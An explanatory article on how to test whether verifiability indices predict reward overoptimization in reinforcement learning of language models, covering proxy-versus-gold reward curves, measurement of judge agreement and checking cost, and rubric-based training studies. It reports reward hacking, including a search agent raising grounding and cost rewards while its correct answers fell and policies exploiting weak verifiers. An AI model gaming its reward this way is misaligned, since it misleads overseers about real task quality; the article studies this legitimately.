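# How to test whether verifiability indices predict degradation in reinforcement learning

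## What does it mean for verifiability to predict training degradation?

Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a language model writes answers, receives a score for each one, and shifts towards the kinds of answer that scored well. The score usually comes from an imperfect substitute for good judgement, such as a second model that imitates human raters or a program that runs tests. With enough training, the model can learn to exploit the substitute's mistakes, so that its score keeps rising while it gets worse at the task. Many people expect this to happen soonest on tasks where good answers are hard to tell from bad ones. A verifiability index is a numerical measure of how easy answers are to check, either for a single prompt or for a whole category of task. If the expectation is right, developers could compute the index before training to identify which categories to watch.

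### Why quality can fall while the score rises

The model being trained is the *policy*, and the score it is trained to increase is the *proxy reward*. In each round, the policy writes several answers to each prompt in a batch, a grader scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring answers more probable and the low-scoring ones less so. For mathematics and code, the grader can be a program that compares the final answer with a key or runs a test suite. For most other tasks, developers show people pairs of answers, record which one they prefer, and train a *reward model* to predict the preference. The proxy reward can rise without the policy really improving, so developers measure improvement with a *gold reward*, a more trusted score of the same answers that they keep out of training.

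Early in training, proxy and gold reward tend to rise together. The reward model learned from answers much like those the policy writes at the start, and it usually ranks the better ones above the worse ones. As training goes on, the policy writes answers that are rare or absent in that data, and the reward model's rankings may no longer be accurate. For example, if the longer answer was always the better one in the data, the reward model will favour length without limit, and the policy will keep lengthening its answers past the point where length helps. *Overoptimization* is training past the point where gold reward stops rising with proxy reward. In what follows, *degradation* is the decline in gold reward within one category of task, by a measure that the experimenter fixes in advance.

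The standard way of studying this comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human labels cost too much to collect at every stage of many training runs, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the gold model, in place of humans. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as the better one. They then trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels, optimized a policy against each of them, and scored the resulting answers with the gold model.

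They optimized in two ways. In best-of-n sampling the policy itself stays as it was: it writes n answers and the experimenter keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning the policy's own weights change. For both, they tracked the KL distance, a measure of how far the distribution of answers has moved from the starting policy's. With d as the square root of that distance, and gold reward set to zero at the start, two curves fitted the gold reward R well:

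- best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

The coefficient a sets how steeply quality climbs, and b sets how strongly the climb reverses. Each method has its own fitted values of a and b. Setting the slope to zero gives the peaks. For best-of-n, the slope is a − 2b·d, so gold reward peaks at d = a/2b, with a height of a²/4b. (a/2b is the distance at which the maximum occurs, although one caption in the paper labels it as the maximum score.) For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b·log d − b, so the peak is at d = e^(a/b − 1), with a height of b·e^(a/b − 1).

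The difference in form matters when comparing categories. Under best-of-n, gold reward returns to its starting level at twice the peak's d. Under reinforcement learning, it returns at e (about 2.7) times the peak's d, so the fall is more drawn out. The reinforcement learning peak is also far more sensitive to b. If a/b is 3, cutting b by 10% raises d at the peak by 11% under best-of-n and by 40% under reinforcement learning. Some secondary pages confuse the two formulas. AgentWiki, for instance, gives the reinforcement learning curve as a√KL − b·KL, which is the best-of-n formula. The correct curve has an infinite slope at d = 0, and Gao and colleagues warn that it probably fails near the origin.

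Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n form after seeing data up to n = 1,000, then found that it still held up to n = 60,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning form also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, with half the error of a quadratic in KL distance. But these curves describe averages over many prompts, and scores on single prompts are much less regular. Gao and colleagues give the example of the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers is a sponge, with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 is a tornado, at −0.34, and the best of 30,000 is a pothole, at 0.55. The proxy score never fell as n increased. A forecast of degradation therefore has to concern categories, or at least large groups of prompts.

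Gao and colleagues' explanation of why gold reward falls bears on verifiability. If the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, selecting answers by proxy reward still raises the gold reward, but by less than it raises the proxy reward. When noise makes up half of the proxy's variance, the gold reward rises half as much. This kind of noise never makes the gold reward fall. That happens only if the proxy is systematically wrong about answers unlike those it was trained on, and Gao and colleagues attribute most of the b term to such errors. In their reinforcement learning runs, b shrank steadily as the proxy reward model got larger, while a barely changed.

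The amount of preference data also limits how much a policy can improve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the set-up with a 70-billion-parameter gold model. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log M and the KL budget, where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the limit set by the data by only about 40%. Optimizing the policy further than the data supports risks overoptimization, and this would apply equally to an easily checked category with little data.

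The same rise and fall occurs in training runs closer to current practice. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a language model graded medical answers against written criteria. With a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, the policy's score on the external benchmark HealthBench peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With a stronger grader, the score was still rising at the last checkpoint.

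Training can degrade even on mathematics. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) describes a run in which a small trained model judged whether mathematical answers were correct. The small judge had done well when tested on a fixed set of answers, but after about 450 iterations its rewards diverged from those of a GPT-4o reference judge, and the reference reward later dropped steeply. The other verifiers in the comparison stayed close to the reference. Mathematics with known answers would score near the top of any verifiability index, so the decline came from the verifier rather than the subject. Degradation depends on both the task and the grader, so an index of the task alone can predict it only to the extent that hard-to-check tasks get worse graders.

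### What the index contains

The index has three ingredients, and the methods for measuring them for each prompt are a subject of their own.

*Agreement* is how often independent judges reach the same verdict on the same answers. Two teachers will almost always agree when marking a spelling test, but often disagree when marking poems. *Checking cost* is the time, money or computation that a reliable judgement takes. Anyone can check a finished sudoku in a minute or two, but fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. *Resolution delay* is the time between an answer and the event that shows whether it was right. For example, it may take years to learn whether a proposed diet does people any good.

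Costly checks can make a grader worse by pushing developers towards cheap substitutes, and long delays can do so by forcing them to reward something they can observe sooner. Low agreement can also make a grader worse, but it causes degradation only if the disagreement comes with a shared bias that a policy can learn to satisfy, such as a preference for confident or long answers. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) gives the usual argument that when annotators disagree, the reward for the same answer depends on who graded it, which adds noise to the training signal in proportion to the disagreement. But by the algebra above, independent noise shrinks the gain without producing a decline, and Aouad and colleagues likewise found that their scaling law survived noisy preference labels. A shared bias may well be common, but it is an extra assumption, and an index that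 counts all disagreement alike could mislead.

### Who expects what

Much of the expectation that verifiability predicts degradation comes from two well-known statements. One is the "verifier's law". *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, by the AI researcher Jason Wei, proposes that how easily an AI system can be trained on a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is". Wei lists five properties that make a task verifiable: everyone agrees what a good solution is, checking takes seconds, many solutions can be checked at once, the check tracks quality closely, and solutions can be ranked by quality. The first three correspond roughly to the index's components. The fourth, which Wei calls low noise, is nearly circular as a predictor of degradation, because degradation can't occur if the check keeps tracking quality throughout training.

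In *Verifiability* (November 2025), Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a similar claim about which jobs AI will automate: "the new most predictive feature to look at is verifiability". He counts a task as verifiable if a model can start it afresh, attempt it many times, and receive an automatic reward for each attempt. By April 2026 he had added an economic factor, that laboratories build training environments for the tasks that bring in revenue, but he was "still not 100% satisfied" with the account (Karpathy, 2026).

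Wei's verifier's law and Karpathy's claim are both about how fast a skill improves. Wei's evidence is that AI systems have solved most benchmarks that are easy to check, and Karpathy's is that verifiable tasks "progress rapidly" while others lag. Neither discusses quality rising and then falling, so even if the verifier's law is true, it doesn't predict which categories will degrade. In terms of the curves, both claims are mostly about the climb, a, while degradation depends on b. The two can vary separately, since the proxy's size affected b but had almost no effect on a in Gao and colleagues' runs. A task with a very long resolution delay might yield so few rewards that the policy hardly changes, so it would improve slowly and degrade little. A task with a fast but flawed check could improve quickly and then degrade a lot.

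A forecast of degradation proper appears in Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, an engineer's book about training runs on one or a few graphics processors. Verma tabulates common tasks with a column headed "proxy gap", and tells readers to treat the column as a "hacking-risk forecast", hacking being the usual word for raising a reward without doing the task better. Some of the rows:

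| Task | What the program checks | Proxy gap |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | match with the known answer | low |
| Repairing real software (SWE-bench) | whether the tests pass | low |
| Other coding tasks | whether tests pass or the patch applies | low to medium |
| Answering questions by search | word overlap with a reference answer | medium |
| Conduct during the search | grounding, cost and redundancy | high |
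| Filling in web forms | final state, plus points for steps on the way | high |

In every one of these rows, a program does the checking immediately, with little compute, and with the same verdict each time. An index based only on how easily the check runs would give the rows nearly equal scores, yet Verma's ratings span the whole range. The rows differ in whether passing the check is itself the goal, and Verma says outright that a reward can be verifiable and still open to gaming. In one run, a search agent earned extra reward for grounding its answers and keeping costs down, and it improved on both while the share of correct answers fell. An index therefore has to measure how easily someone can judge the true quality of an answer, not how easily the current check runs. Verma had also already watched many of these runs, so the ratings are a useful record of experience, but nobody has shown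 that they predict what happens on tasks Verma had not trained on.

### Three hypotheses

"Verifiability predicts degradation" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one may be no evidence for another.

The most modest version of the hypothesis is a correlation across categories, in which a lower index goes with a larger decline in gold reward. To test it, a researcher scores the categories before training, trains on all of them, and compares the ranking by index with the ranking by decline. Nathan Lambert says in the RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* that "optimizing a proxy hard enough always breaks it". If that is right, every category will degrade eventually, and the hypothesis is about which ones degrade first and how far they fall after a given amount of training. A correlation would be enough to show where to look for degradation, but it would not show whether difficulty of checking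 contributes to it. Long proofs, for example, take a lot of work to check but are also hard to write, and the difficulty of the task alone might explain the whole correlation.

A stronger hypothesis is that the index adds information beyond difficulty and other readily available predictors. The test compares two forecasts. One uses what developers already have, such as the starting policy's success rate, the typical length of answers and the proxy's accuracy on held-out comparisons. The other uses all that and the index. The index adds information if it reduces the error on categories not used to build either forecast. Other predictors may already work well. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that proxies with equal error on held-out comparisons are equally robust to optimization, whatever their size or training data. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) examined a flawed verifier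 before training and correctly predicted that the policy would inflate its citations. If auditing the verifier works that well in general, scoring the task's verifiability may add little.

The causal hypothesis is that changing a task's verifiability changes how much it degrades. Testing this requires making answers easier or harder to check while keeping the prompts, the policy and the amount of training fixed. This is at least partly possible because, as Wei notes, people can make a task more verifiable by preparing an answer key or a good set of tests beforehand. The medical runs with a weak and a strong grader come close to this test, but they varied the grader's ability, not how checkable the task was. Paying for answer keys to reduce degradation makes sense only if the causal hypothesis is true, and neither the presence nor the absence of a correlation can establish whether it is. For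 example, if developers put their best graders on the tasks that are hardest to check, the correlation could disappear even if every improvement in checkability reduced degradation.

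## How can agreement, checking cost and resolution delay be measured for each prompt?

To measure agreement, checking cost and resolution delay for a prompt, an experimenter collects answers to it, has people judge them, and records the verdicts, the effort and the eventual outcome, if there is one. The experimenter has to do this before training starts, because otherwise the index may reflect the effects it is meant to predict.

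### Agreement

The simplest measure is *pairwise agreement*. Several judges compare the same two answers, and pairwise agreement is the share of all pairs of judges who gave the same verdict. If n judges each choose between answers A and B, and k of them choose A, it equals

[k(k − 1) + (n − k)(n − k − 1)] / [n(n − 1)]

Small panels measure agreement very coarsely. Three judges can produce only two values, 1 if they are unanimous and 1/3 if they split two to one, and four judges can produce only 1, 1/2 or 1/3. Suppose 80% of all potential judges would choose A. Two picked at random would agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), but a panel of three would score 1 about half the time and 1/3 the other half. Three judges choosing at random between two options would score 1 a quarter of the time.

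Some agreement happens by luck, and a *chance-corrected coefficient* takes this out. The usual one is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the observed agreement, and P_e is the agreement expected if each judge gave verdicts at random at their usual rates. Two judges who each accept 90% of answers at random will agree 82% of the time, and their kappa is zero. Preference datasets often report a weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones.

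For a single comparison, kappa gives no more information than raw agreement. If the two answers appear in random order, P_e is 1/2 and kappa is 2P_o − 1, so with three judges kappa can only be 1 or −1/3. Kappa is more useful for a whole category, or for a prompt with many comparisons.

Agreement depends on which two answers are compared, so each prompt needs many comparisons. Nearly all judges will prefer a correct proof to gibberish, but they may split over two competent proofs. A prompt's score should average agreement over several pairs, with a similar mix of large and small quality gaps for every prompt. Otherwise, a category in which all the models do well will look hard to judge because the answers are close in quality.

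*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for reward models, has roughly the right kind of collection. It contains 3,197 prompts from real users, with answers generated by 14 models chosen from the top to the bottom of public leaderboards. GPT-4 scored the answers, and those with different scores were paired, leaving out the most lopsided pairs. This produced more than 18,000 pairs, or nearly six per prompt. But people judged only a sample of 200 pairs, so the collection has suitable answers but lacks the human verdicts needed for an agreement score. If three people judged each of six pairs, a prompt would have 18 judgements, and its score could take seven values instead of the two possible with a single pair.

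Language models could supply those judgements cheaply, but they may share a bias. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared answers that used personal information about them with answers that did not. A language model predicted their clear preferences correctly 59.6% of the time, and ready-made reward models averaged 58.8%, close to the accuracy of always guessing the more common choice. The automatic judges also picked the personalized answer much more often than the people did. A panel of such judges could therefore agree on the wrong answer, which would give high agreement scores to the prompts where a policy can exploit their shared bias.

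### What disagreement consists of

Low agreement can mean that answers are hard to check, but it can also mean that people want different things. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined two datasets of human preferences to find out why annotators, the people paid to judge answers, disagree. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers with four verdicts each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators preferred different answers and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs diverged, as did 24% in HelpSteer2. Agreement was low, with a weighted kappa of 0.268 in MultiPref and 0.389 in HelpSteer2.

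They then sorted samples of the diverging pairs by cause. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt leaves the task unclear | 20% | 22% |
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Whether the model is able to answer | 4% | 4% |
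| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Errors and made-up content | 14% | 24% |

These percentages are rough. When three members of the team sorted the same pairs independently, their own kappa was just under 0.6.

Most of these causes have little to do with difficulty of checking. One MultiPref prompt asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two answers run to 356 and 53 words. Anyone can judge them in a couple of minutes, but the annotators differed over how much they wanted to read. An index based on raw agreement would group this prompt with one where the judges can't tell whether a medical claim is true. Errors are the cause closest to what a verifiability index is meant to measure, and they appear in only 14% and 24% of the diverging pairs. Asking judges separate questions would help. MultiPref's annotators also recorded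 which answer was more truthful, more helpful and less harmful, so a researcher could compute agreement on truthfulness alone.

Differences of taste may still matter for degradation, because a reward model can clearly favour one answer even when annotators are split. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on HelpSteer2's combined scores and measured how much higher it scored the answer it favoured than the other one. The gap averaged 1.57 points where annotators agreed, 1.22 where they diverged, and 0.86 where most of them called a tie. Training a policy against this model would push it strongly towards one side's taste, for instance in length. Whether gold reward then falls depends on whose taste it reflects.

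Judges also contradict themselves, which limits how much they can agree with anyone else. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants repeated their comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases (68.0%). The rate was 73.9% for comparisons where they had first called an answer "much better" and 58.6% where they had called it "slightly better".

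If we treat these as two-way choices with independent slips, a repeat rate of 68% implies that people gave their own settled verdict 80% of the time. Two such judges would then agree only 68% of the time, for a kappa of 0.36, even if their settled views were identical. The sample is tiny, and a true repeat rate anywhere from the high 50s to the high 70s would fit it. The answers were also unusual because they drew on the participants' own lives. But any study can measure this ceiling on agreement for its own prompts by showing some comparisons twice.

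Repeats also help separate two kinds of disagreement. If each judge is consistent but the judges differ, they probably have different tastes or understand the question differently. For example, one may take "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. If individual judges keep changing their minds, they may have no settled view. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that the second case is common in preference data, citing decades of surveys in which people answered questions on which they had no opinion. In the two datasets they analysed, the inconsistency was skewed in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Systematic errors, unlike independent noise, can make gold reward fall.

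Many published datasets omit much of the disagreement that an index would need. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) collected three to five ratings of each pair of answers, on a scale from −3 to 3, kept the three that agreed best, and dropped the pair if even those differed by more than 2. This is sensible for training a reward model, but it makes the remaining agreement almost meaningless as a measure of the task. If five judges chose between two answers at random, at least three would make the same choice, so the best three would always agree perfectly.

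After the filtering, weighted kappa was 0.890 over 40,476 pairs. It was 0.896 for general prompts, 0.894 for science and mathematics, and 0.897 for code. The similar scores for open-ended chat and programming may reflect the filtering rather than equal verifiability. The multilingual pairs scored a little lower, at 0.857, but a different company annotated them. Its staff gave milder verdicts, and kappa tends to fall when verdicts are bunched together. To compare categories, an experimenter therefore needs every original verdict, including those on discarded pairs, and preferably the same pool of judges throughout.

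### Checking cost

Response time is the easiest measure of checking cost to collect, since annotation software often records it automatically. But it measures when judges felt ready to answer rather than when their verdict became reliable. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), a study of how annotators read the answers they compare, found that they often rejected an answer before finishing it. It also links re-reading to agreement between annotators, but longer and looping reading paths to disagreement. Extra time might thus come from confirming an easy choice or struggling with a hard one.

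*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether response times carry useful information about preferences. Psychologists have found that people choose faster when they strongly prefer one option. ResponseRank therefore trains a reward model to predict which answer won and to assign larger reward differences when the choice was quicker. Some annotators are faster than others and long texts take longer to read, so on the MultiPref dataset it compared times only between choices made by the same annotator on texts of similar length.

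Even so, response time was a poor signal of preference strength. Agreement among the four annotators worked much better, raising accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench 2 by 3.0 percentage points over standard training. With agreement as the signal, the reward model also matched standard training's final benchmark score with about 30% fewer pairs. Response time probably failed partly because the recorded times include other work. MultiPref's annotators also had to rate the strength of their preference, compare the answers on several qualities and write justifications. The experiment tested time as a signal of preference strength, so it does not rule out time as a measure of checking cost. But any measure taken from the same logs would include the same extra work, and text length would still be a confounder.

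A better design sets the required reliability and measures how long judges need to reach it. For example, separate groups of judges could assess the same comparisons with limits of one, five and thirty minutes, while a panel of specialists with no time limit supplies reference verdicts. The checking cost is then the shortest limit at which, say, 90% of verdicts match the reference. If thirty minutes is not enough, the researcher records the cost only as "more than thirty minutes". This takes far more work than reading a log, so it is realistic only for a sample of prompts in each category.

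Time is also only one possible unit, and the choice can change the ranking of categories:

- **Money** puts people and machines on one scale. But it depends on wages and computing prices, so a category's score can change when nothing about the task has. The participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* earned 14 dollars an hour, and a specialist would cost several times that.
- **Expert hours** are steadier, but an hour means little without the qualification attached. Wang and colleagues required relevant degrees for science prompts and software engineering experience for code.
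- **Verifier computation** is easy to record exactly. It covers only the part of the checking that a machine can do, however, and for a software patch it may be a few seconds of tests, while an engineer needs half an hour to see whether the patch does what the user wanted.

Recording hours by level of expertise separately from computation, then converting both to money at stated prices, makes it possible to analyze checking cost in hours, computation or money. Costs can range from a fraction of a cent to hundreds of dollars, so a logarithmic scale makes sense.

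The cost of preparing a check should also be measured separately from the cost of using it. Suppose an expert paid 100 dollars an hour spends two hours writing an answer key. If the policy makes 1,000 attempts at the prompt, the key costs 20 cents per attempt. If the expert instead reads each attempt for ten minutes, the cost is almost 17 dollars per attempt. Whether the prompt is cheap to check depends on whether anyone can write such a key and how many attempts will share it.

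A measure of checking cost can unintentionally depend on how much judges agree. Suppose that each judge is right 80% of the time on one prompt and 90% of the time on another. On the first prompt, a majority of three judges is right 89.6% of the time and a majority of five 94.2%, so a verdict that is at least 90% reliable takes five judges. On the second, one judge is enough. The first prompt would seem to have five times the checking cost, purely because its judges make more mistakes and therefore disagree more. To keep the two measures separate, a study should report the cost of one careful judgement separately from the number of judgements needed.

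### Resolution delay

For a forecasting question, such as whether a central bank will cut interest rates by June, resolution delay is the time between the date someone asked the question and the date the answer became known. Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus publish both dates, along with the rule for deciding the answer, so a researcher can calculate the delay. If a question is still open, the time elapsed so far is only a minimum.

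Most chat prompts have no resolving event. Nothing that happens later will show whether the gold necklace was the better suggestion or whether a poem was good. These prompts need a separate category rather than a very long delay. The index should first record whether a resolving event exists and, if it does, how long it takes to occur.

Even when there are events that could settle a response's quality, the experimenter has to choose one. After a programmer submits a patch, the tests finish within minutes, the project's maintainers may accept it within days, and a hidden fault may come to light a year later. The earliest event is usually the weakest evidence of quality, but more things besides quality have had time to influence the later ones. When Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to predict how often researchers would cite a paper, in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components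 of Preference*, the part of the outcome that stated criteria could not explain was three times larger for papers a decade old. A rule such as "the first event that a specialist would accept as settling the matter" is vague, but better than letting the choice vary from one category to another.

A developer can train a model on questions that have already resolved, provided that the model's training data ends before the outcomes were known. A two-year forecast then has a calendar delay of two years, but the model receives its reward within seconds. If long delays cause degradation by pushing developers towards early substitutes for the real outcome, the calendar delay of an already resolved question shouldn't matter much. Researchers should therefore record the calendar delay, the delay in the training loop, and whether the proxy reward used the real outcome or a substitute.

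### Two existing indices

Two recent projects scored many tasks for something close to verifiability. Neither compared its scores with results from training, but both show how an index can look better supported than it is.

Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, built the RL Feasibility Index to estimate which jobs reinforcement learning could automate. They started from 17,951 tasks in O\*NET, the US government's catalogue of occupations. A language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, read each task description and gave a score of zero to tasks that need a body, which was 43.9% of those scored. It rated the others from 1 to 10 on eight dimensions:

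- how definite the verification is
- how easily software can simulate the setting
- how much of the relevant information is available
- how varied the task is
- how many decisions follow one another
- how frequent and specific the feedback is
- how easily software can operate the tools
- whether the work produces something that others can grade

The index is the unweighted average of the eight dimensions, rescaled to a range of 0 to 100. Data entry keyers scored highest among occupations, at 76. The feedback dimension is its closest measure of resolution delay, but a low score can mean that feedback is late, rare or too general. Like Wei's and Karpathy's claims, the index concerns the initial improvement in quality rather than a later decline.

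Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink checked the index mainly against other models and other indices. Two further language models gave similar ratings, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90 across tasks. This shows that the rubric gives stable results, but not that they are right. The index also correlated at 0.91 across occupations with a well-known measure of exposure to language models. When they left out the physical tasks, that correlation fell to 0.38, and the correlation with the version of the measure based on human ratings fell from 0.85 to −0.10. Much of the agreement had come from the uncontroversial fact that language models don't do physical work. A study of verifiability could get a similarly misleading result if it included a few extreme categories, such as arithmetic and poetry, and reported one correlation for the whole set.

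Spangher and colleagues worked from recorded human choices instead of task descriptions. Their dataset has 2.8 million texts and 42 prediction tasks in seven fields, including mathematics, code, peer review, fiction and humour. In each task, a model has to predict which texts people favoured, for instance which stories won the most votes or which papers a conference accepted. They compared three kinds of predictor:

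- a *verifiable* model, which sees only the results of programs run on the text
- an *articulable* model, which also sees a language model's scores on criteria written in words
- a *full* model, which also reads the text itself and learns from past choices

They scored each model by AUC, the probability that it ranks a favoured text above one that people passed over. Guessing gives 0.5, so the articulable share of a preference is (AUC of the articulable model − 0.5) / (AUC of the full model − 0.5). For votes on short stories, the two AUCs were about 0.665 and 0.792, which gives a share of 57%. They call the remaining 43% the articulability gap, and it may reflect tacit knowledge, which people use but can't put into words. The verifiable share uses the same formula, with the verifiable model's AUC in place of the articulable model's. For humour, the typical shares were 85% articulable and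 30% verifiable, so written criteria capture most of what makes a joke popular, but programs do not.

This measures what people prefer, which can differ sharply from how easily they can check correctness. On a mathematics forum, automated correctness checks barely predicted which answer the asker would accept, with AUCs of at most 0.55. Written criteria, such as clear reasoning without jumps, reached about 0.65.

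People's actual choices supported the scores in 13 of 16 tasks, where the full model's top pick matched those choices more often than the articulable model's did. Spangher and colleagues also used both models to choose among newly generated answers, which resembles best-of-n sampling. The full model's top pick ranked at about the 70th percentile under the articulable model, while the articulable model's top pick ranked at only about the 60th percentile under the full model. This suggests that optimizing for written criteria loses some of what people like. But nobody had judged the new answers, and the team left reinforcement learning to future work.

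Across 28 of the tasks in their analysis, those with a higher articulable share also tended to have a higher verifiable share, with a rank correlation of .63. This correlation may not reflect anything substantial about the fields, because the two measures overlap by construction. The articulable model's inputs include all of the verifiable model's inputs, so its share is the verifiable share plus an extra part. A quantity tends to correlate with a sum that includes it. If the two parts are unrelated and vary equally, the ordinary correlation between the verifiable share and the sum is 1/√2, or about .71.

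Spangher and colleagues checked this on an earlier set of 23 tasks by shuffling the extra part among them, which destroys any real relationship between the two parts. The correlation still averaged .67, compared with .84 before shuffling, which is some sign of a genuine link. For the full set of 28 tasks, they removed the overlap by asking what fraction of the articulable part was also verifiable, a fraction that can be high or low whatever the size of the articulable part. The correlation shrank to .23, with a 95% interval from −.18 to .60. It dropped to .07 without the coding tasks and rose to .37 without humour. The corrected figure is also biased, because the articulable model's AUC is now in the numerator of one fraction and the denominator of the other, so errors in measuring it pull the correlation down. There are too few tasks to tell whether the link is real.

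### One score or three

In the RL Feasibility Index, a single underlying factor accounted for 69% of the variation in the eight ratings, which offers some support for combining components into an average. But one model gave all eight ratings in a single response, after writing down what it thought the main obstacle was, so its general impression of the task could have influenced every rating. Separate measurements of agreement, checking cost and resolution delay might be much less closely related.

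It is safer to keep agreement, checking cost and resolution delay as separate predictors than to average them. They would affect degradation through different mechanisms, and an average can hide the one that matters. A prompt with instant feedback and sharply divided judges could get the same score as one with a slow outcome and complete agreement. An average also has no natural value for the many prompts without a resolving event. However, three predictors need more data than one, and noise in each one adds to the amount needed. A reasonable compromise is to specify in advance a secondary predictor that averages agreement and checking cost, with equal weights after putting both on a common scale. Choosing the weights afterwards to fit the observed degradation would make the average look more predictive than it is.

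The index must not share measurements with the outcome. If the same judges supply both the agreement scores and the gold reward, careless judges will lower agreement in the categories they rate and also distort the measured decline there. The resulting correlation would come from the judges rather than the tasks. Using different judges for the two measurements, and measuring agreement on answers not used to calculate the gold reward, prevents this.

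## How should the decline in gold reward be measured for each category?

After fixing the index, the experimenter trains the policy, saves copies of it at intervals (checkpoints), and scores each checkpoint's answers to get one curve of gold reward for each category. To compare the curves with the index, the experimenter has to reduce each curve to a single number, and reasonable ways of doing this can give different answers about which category degraded more.

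### Four candidate outcomes

The most direct measure is the *peak-to-final drop*, the highest gold reward during training minus the gold reward at the end. It tends to overstate the decline because the highest of several noisy scores is usually above the true value. Suppose that true quality is flat over ten checkpoints and each score has an independent standard error of 0.01. On average, the highest score will be about 0.015 above the true level, so the category will seem to have declined by that much. With a standard error of 0.02, the false drop is about 0.03. To avoid this bias, the experimenter can find the peak with half of the prompts and measure the drop with the other half.

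The *growth of the proxy–gold gap* is how much more the proxy reward exceeds the gold reward at the end of training than at the start. This measure is meaningful only if both rewards use the same scale, for example if both are the share of the same criteria that an answer meets. A growing gap means that the policy's score from its grader is improving faster than its actual performance. But if the proxy is the gold reward plus independent noise, the gap grows while gold reward is still rising.

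The *KL distance at the peak* is how far the policy can move from its starting point before gold reward stops rising. A fragile category would peak at a small distance. The peak is hard to locate when the curve has a flat top, and if gold reward is still rising when training ends, the experimenter learns only that the peak is at a larger distance than training reached.

The *exploitation rate* is the share of newly rewarded items that a stronger judge rejects. It suits training on rubrics, where each answer earns reward for meeting separate written criteria.

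### How the choice can reverse a ranking

The exploitation rate comes from *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a study by Scale AI. The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on either 12,519 medical prompts or 19,806 science prompts, each with its own rubric. A verifier decided whether the answer met each criterion in its rubric, and the proxy reward was the weighted share of criteria met. In each domain, one run used a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, with all other settings the same.

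The gold reward came from a panel of three stronger models: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The panel applied the same rubrics to the same answers as the verifiers, so any gap between proxy and gold rewards came from differences in how the judges applied the criteria. On answers from the untrained policy, the weak verifier agreed with the panel on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. The strong verifier agreed on 92.1% in both domains.

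The team scored answers to 300 held-out prompts per domain every 25 training steps. For each criterion, let N be 1 if the verifier accepts it now but did not at the previous checkpoint, and 0 otherwise. Let J be 1 if all three panel judges reject it, and let w be its weight in the rubric. Summing over all criteria and prompts,

exploitation rate = Σ w·N·J / Σ w·N

If the verifier newly accepts criteria with a total weight of 100, and the whole panel rejects 40 of that, the rate is 40%.

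Under the weak verifier, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong verifier, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, without an upward trend. For policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters trained on medicine with the weak verifier, the rate also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points. The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the kinds of error were mostly similar. Most often, it accepted an answer that met only one part of a multi-part criterion.

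Which domain degraded more under the weak verifier depends on the outcome:

| Outcome | Medicine | Science | Worse domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final exploitation rate | 65% | 75% | science |
| Rise in exploitation rate | 26 points | 12 points | medicine |
| Peak-to-final drop in the panel's reward (scale 0 to 1) | 0.020 | 0.005 | medicine |
| The same drop as a share of the gain before it | 15% | 9% | medicine |

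The level is probably higher in science largely because the verifier was less accurate there before training. On answers from the untrained policy, it wrongly accepted 19.8% of science criteria and 10.3% of medical ones. The rise is therefore a better measure of the effect of training than the level.

A rising exploitation rate doesn't imply a decline in quality. In medicine, the panel's reward climbed from 0.246 at the start of training to 0.379 at step 250, although the panel was already rejecting about two in five newly accepted criteria at the first checkpoint. The rate can also rise without any increase in mistakes. Once the policy meets most of the criteria it can, fewer new acceptances reflect real improvements, so mistakes make up a larger share of them.

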